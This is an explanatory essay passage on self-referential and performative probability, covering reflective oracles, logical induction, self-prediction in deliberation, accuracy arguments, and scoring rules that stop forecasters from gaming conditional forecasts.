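Suppose the reasoner knows its own probability for *L* exactly. If that probability is below 0.5, such as 0.3, the reasoner can see that *L* is true and should give it probability 1. If it is 0.5 or higher, the reasoner can see that *L* is false and should give it probability 0. But a probability of 1 makes *L* false and a probability of 0 makes it true, so no exactly known probability for *L* can be right. Self-trust also fails, because P(*L* | my probability of *L* is *p*) is 1 for every *p* below 0.5 and 0 for every other *p*.

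The trouble with *L* comes from combining exact self-knowledge with a response that jumps from above the diagonal to below it. Self-reference alone does not cause it. Let *T* be the sentence "My probability for *T* is above 0.5". A reasoner who gives *T* probability 1 is right, and so is one who gives it 0, and both can know their probabilities exactly. If the response is continuous, some probability is right, as 0.5 was for the first bank.

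A reasoner could avoid the problem by breaking the laws of probability, which some philosophers allow for beliefs about one's own choices. Three other proposals keep the laws, at least in the long run, but limit what the reasoner can know about its exact probability or how it can use it.

### Knowing a probability only to within an interval

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published a theorem that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it weren't. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in this theorem. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote the paper. They replaced truth with probability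 and allowed a system to know its own probabilities only to within open intervals. For any sentence *A* and any fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(*A*) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(*A*) < *b*") = 1.

A system that gives *A* probability 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and even between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

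Under this rule, the system must give *L* probability 0.5. If P(*L*) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of *L*, which would make P(*L*) equal to 1. If P(*L*) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that *L* was false, which would make P(*L*) equal to 0. At 0.5 neither argument works, because every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides.

The system therefore assigns probability 1 to P(*L*) being above 0.49, above 0.499, and above any other fraction smaller than one half. Yet it also assigns probability 1/2 to P(*L*) being below one half, as though P(*L*) might fall short by less than any positive fraction.

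The rule's interval has to exclude its endpoints. A reader's comment on *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* quotes a version that begins "if *a* ≤ P(*A*) ≤ *b*" but leaves the conclusion unchanged. With *a* = 0.5, that version would make the system certain that P(*L*) is above 0.5, which would bring back the contradiction.

The approach provides neither exact self-knowledge nor a method of calculating the probabilities. It uses a fixed-point theorem. As with the 1954 proofs about public forecasts, the theorem shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to find them. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to a week-long workshop.

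The system also can't believe that it follows the rule. If it were certain that its probabilities were coherent and obeyed the rule, it could repeat the argument above and conclude that P(*L*) is exactly 0.5. But *L* would then be false, so the system would have to give it probability 0, which is a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system can't even give a positive probability to being coherent and obeying the rule. The system therefore can't trust itself to know its own probabilities approximately, even though people outside it can.

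A reasoner can still have exact self-knowledge if we limit that knowledge in another way. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* builds on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false. Its rule is roughly that if it is *true* that the reasoner's probability for *A* is at least some number, the reasoner is certain of this. The rule doesn't apply to *L*, because the claim that P(*L*) is at least 0.5 is neither true nor false.

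### Answering at random on the threshold

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider computer programs that need to predict one another. One program can sometimes predict another by running it, but if each runs the other, neither will finish. The paper therefore gives the programs an *oracle*, which in computer science is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A program can query the oracle about whether the chance that program *M* returns 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the chance is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

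Suppose *M* queries the oracle on whether *M*'s own chance of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the chance were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes and *M* would never return 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no and *M* would always return 1. The chance must therefore be exactly 0.5, with the oracle answering yes half the time. If the threshold in the query is 0.8 instead, the oracle answers yes a fifth of the time and *M* returns 1 with probability 0.8.

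Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions at once. The random answers are independent of one another, so *M* can't use one answer to work out the next, much as Frieda couldn't react to a number that Foster and Vohra's forecaster hadn't drawn yet. The drawback is that the oracle's answer is uninformative at the threshold. A program can still learn a lot about its own chances by asking about other values of *p*, but it can't reliably do one thing when a chance is exactly 0.5 and another when it is slightly lower.

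The oracle also resolves the contest in which Moriarty tries to choose the same railway station as Holmes. Suppose both are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. Moriarty would predict Holmes's choice and go to the same station, so Holmes should have picked the other. With the oracle, each program queries the oracle about which station gives it the better chance of winning. If either program chose one station more often, the other would take advantage of this, so the oracle's answers are consistent only if both programs choose each station half the time.

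This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the programs play when a game has several. It also determines the behavior of a program that queries the oracle on whether its own chance of returning 1 is above 0.5, and returns 1 exactly when the answer is yes. Such a program may return 1 always, never, or half the time, and the oracle predicts it correctly in each case.

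### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. A standard learning agent predicts what it will observe after each action it might take. An agent of this kind also predicts which action it will take. It starts with many hypotheses about the whole "universe", including its own behaviour and everyone else's, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As it observes events, including its own actions, it shifts weight to the hypotheses that predicted them and chooses actions using the resulting predictions.

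These agents strongly influence what they predict, since their predictions determine their actions. Their predictions still converge on the true probabilities if the true universe is among their hypotheses, a condition that economists call a *grain of truth*. This holds even if the universe changes over time, so the other agents may be learning too.

A grain of truth is hard to provide. If an agent considers every hypothesis that an ordinary program could carry out, weighing them all takes more than an ordinary program can do, so its hypotheses include neither its own behaviour nor that of another agent like it. With a reflective oracle, an agent that weighs all programs with access to the oracle can itself be such a program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that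 an ordinary program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's behaviour, though nobody can tell how close they have come. It also notes that the players must all use the same oracle and that this assumption is hard to justify. The assumption is a large one because players with different oracles might expect different equilibria.

An agent that predicts itself can treat its own action as evidence about what others will do. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that assigns probability *r* to its copy making the same choice expects 2*r* dollars from cooperating and 3 − 2*r* from defecting, so it cooperates if *r* is above 0.75. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents assign more probability to universes with similar agents, because those universes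 have shorter descriptions.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation, however. If each agent believes the other will defect whatever it does, both defect, and every prediction about what actually happens comes true. Each may be wrong about what would follow if it cooperated, but neither finds out because neither cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove only that their agents approach a *subjective* equilibrium, in which each agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs.

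### A market in sentences

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes *logical induction* as a kind of stock market, which doesn't need an imaginary oracle. A program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them every day while a slower process produces proofs. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. If the program assigns a probability of 0.7, anyone may buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The program is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited sum. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

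Suppose there is a new sentence each day, *L*ₙ, which states that its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents.

| Price of *L*ₙ on day *n* | *L*ₙ is | Profit from buying a share | Profit from selling a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 cents | true | 51 cents | −51 cents |
| 49.99 cents | true | 50.01 cents | −50.01 cents |
| 50 cents | false | −50 cents | 50 cents |
| 51 cents | false | −51 cents | 51 cents |

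A trader who bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would win every day. Logical induction excludes this trader by requiring that orders change continuously with the price. A trader may, for example, buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and adjust its orders evenly in between, so that it trades nothing at 50. The program works out in advance how a growing collection of traders would respond, and uses Brouwer's theorem to find prices that give them no way to profit.

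Traders may react to smaller price differences over time, perhaps a tenth of a cent at first and later a thousandth, so the price has to get closer and closer to 50 cents. The general theorem, called *paradox resistance*, is that if each day's sentence states that its own price that day is below *p*, where *p* is a fraction between 0 and 1, the price approaches *p*.

These prices also have to be calibrated. If they were always slightly above 50 cents, every *L*ₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling a share every day. If they were always slightly below, a trader could profit by buying. The prices therefore fall on both sides of 50 cents, in a pattern that no efficient trader can exploit, and about half the sentences are true. If the threshold is 80 cents, the price is just below it on about 80% of days.

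The exact guarantee is slightly weaker. The average gap between price and truth settles at zero if it settles at all, and otherwise it keeps returning close to zero. It can fail to settle even when every price is reasonable. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether a certain digit of π is even, and that digit is too far out for anyone to calculate in time. The next ten sentences all depend on another such digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but if the third of these digits is even, at least 100 of the first 111 sentences are true.

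### What the market knows about itself

The *introspection* theorem shows that logical inductors learn their own current prices to within a margin that shrinks over time. For example, suppose someone efficiently generates a new sentence each day, along with the claim that the sentence's price that day is between 60 and 70 cents. The claim's price is close to $1 if the sentence's price is inside that range by more than the margin, and close to zero if it is outside by more than the margin. The theorem doesn't determine the claim's price when the sentence's price is within the margin of 60 or 70 cents. This resembles Christiano's open intervals, but a program can calculate a logical inductor's probabilities.

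A logical inductor also satisfies a form of Reflection, because today's price approaches today's expectation of the price on any suitable later day. If the market expected a sentence's price to rise, traders would buy it now and push up today's price. The standard counterexamples to Reflection, in which people expect to get drunk or forget things, don't apply because a logical inductor's prices change only as it processes more proofs and does more calculation.

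Roughly, the *self-trust* theorem is that if the program learns that a sentence's price tomorrow will be above *p*, its price today should be at least *p*. The exact version gives each possible price tomorrow a weight, which is 0 for prices up to *p*, rises evenly to 1 over a small margin, and stays at 1 above that. Today's expectation of this weight, counted only when the sentence is true, is at least *p* times today's expectation of the weight in all cases, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

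The theorem needs this gradual weight because of sentences like *L*ₙ. One such sentence says that its own price tomorrow will be below 50 cents. A logical inductor gives it a probability near 0 conditional on tomorrow's price being exactly 50 cents, since the sentence would then be false. Conditional on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is about one half. So van Fraassen's formula fails for such sentences if we apply it to exact values, but holds approximately if we blur them.

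All these results concern what happens eventually. No program can calculate in general how long the prices will take to become accurate, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

### Sensitivity to the exact value

The three proposals give some support to the idea that calibration requires insensitivity to the exact output. In Christiano's system, the reasoner can't access the exact probability. Programs that consult a reflective oracle get random answers at the exact threshold. In logical induction, the traders can't react abruptly to the exact price.

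But in each case the limit applies to whoever uses the probability, not to the event. *L*ₙ is as sensitive to its price as a sentence could be, because a change of a billionth of a cent can change whether it is true. An onlooker with enough computing power could calculate the day's price exactly, see whether it was below 50 cents, and make about 50 cents a day by trading on the answer. Prices that are calibrated for every efficient trader would be almost useless to this onlooker as probabilities.

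The results therefore suggest that a calibrated reasoner can't make full use of its own exact probability for a sentence that becomes false as soon as that probability reaches some value. They don't show that a calibrated reasoner has no influence on what it predicts. The limit doesn't apply to other sentences, such as *T*. A reasoner who gives *T* probability 1 can know that probability exactly and be right, even though the truth of *T* depends entirely on it.

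Calibration and accuracy can also conflict for these sentences. When the threshold is 50 cents, no price has a Brier score better than 0.25, so the calibrated price is about as accurate as any. When the threshold is 80 cents, calibrated prices are just below 80 cents on about four days in five, scoring about 0.04, and at or just above 80 cents on the other days, scoring about 0.64. The average score is about 0.16. A program that set the price at 79.9 cents every day would make every sentence true and score about 0.04. It would be much more accurate but badly calibrated, and a trader could buy a share from it every day for 79.9 cents and collect a dollar.

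## Beliefs about one's own choices

In *Leap*, a case the philosopher Hilary Greaves described in 2013, a climber has to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of getting across always equals the probability he gives it when he jumps, so if he is 30% sure he will make it, his chance is 30%. The case resembles an older example from William James, who imagined a mountaineer who could escape only by a terrible leap and was more likely to survive it if he believed he could.

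In another of Greaves's cases, *Promotion*, an employee has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who don't expect it. The employee can't hide what she thinks, so if her confidence that she'll be promoted is *p*, her chance of promotion is 1 − *p*.

Beliefs have response functions, as public forecasts do, even though these people announce nothing. In Promotion, *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, so the only correct belief is 0.5. In Leap, *f*(*p*) = *p*, so every belief is correct, as was every notice the shopkeeper Emil posted.

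### What evidence can settle

Suppose the climber has records of thousands of jumps by people exactly like him. Of those who were 30% confident, 30% got across, as did 90% of those who were 90% confident. From the records, he can work out what his chance would be at each level of confidence, but not how confident to be. If he learns that 60% of all the jumpers got across, he learns only that their average confidence was 60%. More records wouldn't help, because every level of confidence he might adopt is already consistent with them.

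A concern for accuracy doesn't settle what the climber should believe either. If his chance of success equals his confidence *p*, his expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence and 0 if he is certain either way. If he cared only about accuracy, he would want to be certain, but it wouldn't matter whether he was certain of succeeding or of falling. Wanting to live gives him an excellent reason to prefer the belief that he will succeed, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true.

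In Promotion, the employee does have evidence that picks out one belief. If she knows how her boss behaves, she can work out that only 0.5 is correct, and 0.5 also has the best expected Brier score, 0.25. But it isn't the best belief for her career. If she were certain of being passed over, she would get the job, though her belief would be completely wrong.

Confidence usually has a weaker effect than in either case. Suppose someone resolves to exercise every day for a year, and with confidence *p* has a chance *f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.25*p* of keeping it up. The only correct belief is about 7%, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Complete confidence would raise the chance to 30%, more than four times as high, but would overestimate it by 70 percentage points. So evidence can determine what to believe even when the belief affects the outcome. Evidence leaves the belief open only when more than one value of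 *p* satisfies *f*(*p*) = *p*.

### Can people predict what they are about to decide?

Everyday decisions are a lot like Leap. Suppose Jana is choosing between red and white wine with dinner. She can have whichever she likes, and if she concludes "I'll have the red", she will be right. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that while she is still choosing, she shouldn't assign any probability to either choice. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. He didn't object to other people predicting what she will order, or to her predicting what she will order next week.

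In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing don't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that they don't give their options any probabilities at all.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends the strong thesis with an argument about bets, which runs roughly as follows. Suppose Jana prefers red.

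1. Principles of rational choice are useful only if they sometimes exclude something the chooser could do.
2. An option is open to Jana only if she isn't certain that she won't take it.
3. If she has a probability for choosing red, it equals her *betting rate*, the largest share of a prize that she would pay for a ticket that wins if she chooses red.
4. Suppose the prize is $10. Jana can buy the ticket and then choose red, so she makes money at any price below $10 and loses nothing at $10. Her betting rate is therefore 1.
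5. It follows that she is certain to choose red, that white isn't open to her, and that the principles of rational choice have nothing to exclude.

The same reasoning would apply to every choice, which contradicts the first premise. Levi concludes that Jana should not have a probability for choosing red. He doesn't claim that having one would be incoherent. She could have one, but it would be a "useless epiphenomenon", because she couldn't use it to price bets or compare her options.

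Spohn's earlier argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that people's bets on their own actions don't depend on the odds. Suppose drinking red wine is worth $4 more to Jana than drinking white. A $10 ticket that pays $15 if she chooses white offers a profit of $5, so she should buy it and drink white. A $4 ticket that pays $6 has the same odds but offers a profit of only $2, so she should refuse it and drink red. If her willingness to bet measured how likely she thought she was to choose white, she would buy both tickets or refuse both.

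Rabinowicz thinks both arguments fail. Spohn assumes that once Jana has bought the $10 ticket, she is certain that she will drink white, and so certain that she will act rationally. But if she can work out which choice is rational, that certainty conflicts even with the weak thesis. Against Levi, Rabinowicz objects that Jana's willingness to both buy the ticket and choose red doesn't show that she would buy the ticket on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. Likewise, if Jana has any doubt that she will choose red, paying $10 for a ticket that can return at most $10 is a bad deal.

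Levi replies that this doubt cannot arise, because buying the ticket and choosing red is a single option under her control. To consider the bet on its own, she would have to regard her choice of wine as outside her control, and then she wouldn't be deliberating.

Levi may be right about what Jana would pay, but there is reason to doubt his third premise. A ticket that pays her for ordering red gives her a reason to order red, so the price she would accept reflects what she can bring about rather than what she expected before the offer. Similarly, a goalkeeper who would bet heavily against his own team may have thought, before being offered the bet, that his team would probably win. Levi acknowledges that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates.

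Rabinowicz considers a case in which Jana forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that the ticket can't influence her choice. This works for next week's wine, but a defender of the strong thesis can answer that she decides on tonight's wine and the bet at the same moment, so she has no time to forget.

### Predictions that don't guide the choice

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek disagrees with Spohn's claim that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have probabilities for things under one's own control. He points out that people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. While choosing her wine, Jana can surely judge that she is more likely to order red than to order red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to order a glass of petrol.

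Hájek also rejects several steps in Levi's argument. Jana may be certain that she won't drink petrol and still be able to drink it. She needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, because she may have evidence that she sometimes doesn't. Even if she were certain of that, she might need time to work out which choice was rational, and until then she would be unsure what she would choose. If Levi replies that an ideally rational person sees the answer at once, such a person never deliberates, and the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

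The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for other things that depend on one's choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife being worried. He would also have to lose these probabilities when he started deliberating and regain them when he finished, without having learned anything. And if he were deciding between two jobs and one university suddenly offered him another $10,000 a year, he would naturally think he had become more likely to go there, even while still deciding.

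These objections make the strong thesis hard to accept, but Levi seems right about a narrower claim, that the probability that Jana will choose red gives her no reason to choose it. If she ordered red because she thought she was likely to, she would be in the climber's position, with no basis for choosing which probability to start from. The probability can still be useful for other purposes. For example, her husband can reasonably ask how likely she is to want white when he is deciding whether to put a bottle in the fridge.

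Hájek reports that Huw Price, who has defended the thesis, more recently suggested something similar: people who are deliberating may have such probabilities, but these don't guide the decision. Liu and Price connect the thesis with what philosophers call *transparency*. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you normally consider the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, when Jana asks herself whether she will have the red, she considers whether to have it.

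A ban on self-prediction would also be a problem for people who know their own weaknesses. For example, someone who usually regrets her third glass of wine may do well to ask for the bill after the second. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) concludes that the usual arguments don't justify a general ban on using predictions about oneself when deciding what to do.

Levi thought the issue had large consequences for decision theory. He held that Richard Jeffrey's version couldn't be a theory of deliberation, because in it people assign probabilities to their own actions just as they do to everything else. Rabinowicz is less worried, because comparing two options requires the probability of each result *given* each option, but not the probabilities of the options themselves.

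But conditional probabilities like these can determine the missing ones. Suppose a waiter guesses whether Jana will order red or white wine. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he guessed red if she orders red, and a 20% chance that he guessed red if she orders white. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that she will order red if he guessed red, and a 20% chance that she will order red if he guessed white. Rabinowicz gives the equations for such a case, and with these numbers their only solution is a 50% probability that she orders red. To avoid having a probability for her choice, she would have to give up some of her opinions about the waiter.

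### Intentions as predictions

In 1989, the philosopher David Velleman argued that an intention is a kind of prediction, a belief that makes itself true and that the person forms partly because it will do so. When Jana decides on red, she comes to believe that she will have red, and this belief leads her to order it.

Velleman explains the belief's effect by assuming that people want to know and understand what they are doing. In his example, someone walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't remember why, and stops. Once a person expects to do something, doing it satisfies this desire for understanding, while doing something else would be puzzling. The expectation therefore adds to any other motives the person has.

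On this view, Jana doesn't need evidence of what she will order before she forms the belief, because either belief would be true if she formed it. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. Her belief avoids the problem with wishful thinking, which is that wanting something to be true usually doesn't make it so. It also isn't arbitrary, since she bases it on her reasons for preferring red.

The account fits best when a decision is almost sure to lead to the action. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, gives the example of a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows how absent-minded he is on his bicycle. Ordering wine is close to Leap, where any belief comes true, while remembering the bookshop is more like the resolution to exercise. Deciding improves the chances, but past experience still shows how likely success is.

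### Beliefs that buy accuracy

If beliefs can change the facts, perhaps people should adopt whichever beliefs would turn out to be most accurate. Philosophers already use accuracy to defend rules of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that these defences use the methods of ordinary decision theory. Suppose someone gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, which breaks the laws of probability because the two should add up to 100%. The sum of the squared errors is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Someone who said 60% and 40% would get 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. For any set of probabilities that breaks the laws, there is another set that is more accurate whatever happens.

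Michael Caie showed in 2013 that the argument can give the opposite result when belief affects truth. His example is essentially the sentence *L* from the previous section, "My probability for *L* is below 0.5". If a person gives *L* a probability of 0.5, *L* is false. The probability laws require them to give its denial 0.5 as well, so their squared errors add up to 0.5. Every other lawful pair of probabilities has a larger total error. But if they keep *L* at 0.5 and give its denial a probability of 1, the total falls to 0.25. Caie concluded that someone who cares about accuracy may be rationally required to break the probability laws.

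Such a person would pay 50 cents for a ticket on *L* and a dollar for a ticket on its denial, when the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar. But the law-abiding person would also lose money, because he would pay 50 cents for the ticket on *L* alone, which is certain to be worthless.

Greaves describes a stranger case, in which one false belief lets a person have several true ones. A woman in a garden can see a child playing in front of her. Other children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she believes to degree *q* that there is a child in front of her, each of the others has a 1 − *q*/2 chance of coming out. Suppose there are ten of them. If she is certain of what she sees, each has a 50% chance of coming out, and her best guesses about them have an expected total error of 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out,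 and she can predict this correctly. Her total error is then 1, all of it from her belief about the child she can see. With four children in the summerhouse, every value of *q* would give an expected total error of 1. With fewer, she would minimize her expected error by being certain of what she sees.

These totals depend on using the Brier score and on counting every belief equally. Still, most people would think it irrational to deny that the child is there, no matter how much doing so increased total accuracy.

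James Joyce, and separately Konek and Levinstein, reply that this misunderstands what belief is for. We act to change the world to suit us, but our beliefs are supposed to fit the world as it is. We should therefore judge a belief by how close it is to the facts, without giving it credit for having changed them. The woman's denial fails this test because the child is there. If she badly wanted accurate beliefs about the other ten, paying a hypnotist to make her doubt her eyes might be a sensible action, even though the belief it produced would be irrational.

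The disagreement closely matches the earlier contrast between performatively stable reports, which fit the outcomes they produce, and performatively optimal ones, which score best.

| Case | Beliefs that fit the facts once someone holds them | Beliefs with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Any chance of success from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The sentence *L* | None | 0.5 for *L*, and 1 for its denial |
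| The garden with ten other children | 1 for the child in view, and 0.5 for each of the others | 0 for the child in view, and 1 for each of the others |

Judging beliefs by fit gives a sensible answer in the garden example, but it allows the climber to believe anything and rules out every exact probability for *L*.

Jennifer Carr identified another problem. The ordinary rules of decision theory count the effects of a choice, and under those rules accuracy no longer supports the probability laws in cases like Caie's. We can keep the laws by leaving the effects out, but then we are no longer using the ordinary rules, and we have to explain why accuracy matters so much if we shouldn't always choose the beliefs that would bring about more of it.

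### Does probability theory apply to what we influence?

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, drew a more general conclusion in 2018. He pictured the world as a diagram of causes, with the reasoner at one point. Things that affect the reasoner are in its past, and things it affects are in its future. He called everything else *space-like separated*, a term from relativity for events too far apart for either to affect the other.

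The usual argument for following the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them could have done better in every possible world, like the person with inconsistent beliefs about rain. Garrabrant observed that this argument assumes the facts don't depend on what the person believes. It therefore supports using probabilities for things space-like separated from us, but not for things in our future. He added that we don't need probabilities for things in our past because we know them.

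Garrabrant was using "the past" in a special sense in that last claim. Some readers took it in the ordinary sense and found the claim absurd, since historians and detectives are often uncertain about the past. If a coin has landed under someone's hand, the result can't affect what you believe until the hand moves, so it counts as space-like separated from you. Similarly, the date on which the Sun will swallow the Earth isn't in your future, because your beliefs have no effect on it.

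A more serious objection was that the reasoner is just another part of the world, so we can account for its effects with ordinary probability theory by including it in the model. This works well for an onlooker. Someone who thinks the climber is equally likely to be 20% or 80% confident can give him a 50% chance of getting across.

This method works less well for the climber himself. If he includes himself in the model, the result is that his chance of success equals his confidence, which he already knew. For the employee hoping for promotion, the same method gives a definite answer of 0.5, and for *L* it shows that no exact probability is right. So the objection is correct that probability theory can describe people whose beliefs affect the facts. But Garrabrant's point was about why we should follow the laws of probability, and Caie's example supports him, because in that example the usual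 argument from accuracy favours breaking those laws.

The reader who raised this objection also cited Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, without reference to time or accuracy. If we accept those requirements for facts we influence, we have a reason to follow the laws there too. But the theorem doesn't determine how confident the climber should be, because both 10% and 90% are consistent with everything he knows.

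## Ways to combine accuracy with influence

Forecasters who gain by exaggerating do so through a loop: they choose a forecast with their score in mind, the forecast affects what people do, those actions affect the outcome, and the outcome affects the score. Keeping the forecast secret breaks the loop, but then nobody can use the forecast to decide what to do. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for other places to break the loop.

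### One forecast for each action

At the hospital with the preventive drug, no single forecast for diabetic patients could be correct, because doctors responded to each one in a way that made it wrong. A statistician can avoid this by giving two numbers, a 30% risk without the drug and a 10% risk with it. Doctors who see both will give the drug, so the 10% will be correct unless the pharmacy runs out, in which case the 30% will be.

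A conditional forecast gives one number for each possible action. Boeken and colleagues cite climate scientists, who forecast global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Conditional forecasts also solve the stylized Covid problem, in which any forecast that gave only one number was badly wrong. The forecaster reports that many cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Officials then impose distancing, and the forecast is right.

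The two numbers affect patients' health as much as a single forecast would, since doctors still give the drug because of them. They stay correct as long as the forecast has no further effect on whether a patient gets an infection once the doctor has decided on treatment, but this may not hold. A patient who hears "30%" may take better care of the wound, so the forecast affects infections through the patient's behavior as well as the doctor's decision. The forecast can also change which patients get the drug. If doctors start treating robust patients as well as frail ones, the infection rate among treated patients falls, although the drug works no better than before.

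Conditional forecasts suit a doctor or an official, who controls the action that the forecast is conditional on. They are less useful to a depositor, who can't control what other depositors do. She may learn that her bank has a 90% chance of failing if most people withdraw their money and a 5% chance if few do, but she still needs to know how many will. A public forecast of that number would have the original problem of affecting what it predicts.

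### Actions that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts create a new way to cheat, because the outcome tests only the forecast for the action people took. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% risk of dying with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. If an analyst reports both numbers honestly, doctors give extra care, and her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she instead claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, doctors give ordinary care. Her forecast for ordinary care is correct, so her expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Seventy more patients in every hundred die, and her false forecast is never tested because no patient gets extra care.

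She gains because outcomes are easier to predict for patients who get ordinary care. An analyst at the hospital with the preventive drug would have no such reason to lie, because the drug makes outcomes both better and more predictable.

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule doesn't help much. Hudson explains that their theorem covers *symmetric* rules, which treat all outcomes alike, and decision makers who always take the action with the best forecast. Under any symmetric rule that rewards accuracy, an honest forecast of 10% survival has the same expected score as an honest forecast of 90%, and a higher one than an honest forecast of 80%. An analyst who wants the highest score would therefore rather have doctors choose a treatment that 10% of patients survive than one that 80% survive.

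The same problem affects *decision markets*, in which people trade on what will happen if an organization takes a particular action. A company might open one market in its future profits if it replaces its chief executive and another in its profits if it doesn't. It then chooses the option with the higher price and cancels all trades in the other market. A trader who pushes down the price of one option may prevent the company from choosing it, and then loses no money on those trades because they are cancelled.

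Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being the one taken, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability that the action had. Suppose doctors follow the better forecast 99% of the time and do the opposite 1% of the time. If they take the unlikely action, they multiply the analyst's squared error by 100. When she is honest, her average penalty is

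0.99 × (0.16/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.09/0.01) = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by changing which action doctors favour. If she claims a 95% risk with extra care, her average penalty rises to about 0.81, because she now receives a large penalty for the occasional patient who gets extra care.

This method leaves the forecast's effect on patients almost intact, but it requires doctors to deliberately give some patients the worse treatment. In every thousand patients, ten would miss out on extra care, and about seven of them would die as a result. Randomizing one time in 10,000 would cause fewer deaths, but the analyst would then learn about her score for ordinary care almost entirely from very rare cases with enormous weights. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probability that they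 would have taken it.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes hiring two forecasters and paying each their own score minus the other's. Getting doctors to choose the more predictable action then improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

For each action, the doctors use only the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose Ann and Ben both report the true 90% risk for ordinary care. For extra care, each can report the true risk of 20% or falsely report 95%.

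| | Ben reports 20% | Ben claims 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports 20% | Doctors give extra care, and the analysts tie | Doctors give extra care, and Ann wins by 0.56 |
| Ann claims 95% | Doctors give extra care, and Ben wins by 0.56 | Doctors give ordinary care, and the analysts tie |

If both lie, doctors withhold extra care, but either analyst can then win by telling the truth. An analyst also doesn't gain by making a bad action look good. If Ann claimed that only 10% of patients die with ordinary care, doctors would choose it and she would lose to Ben by 0.64.

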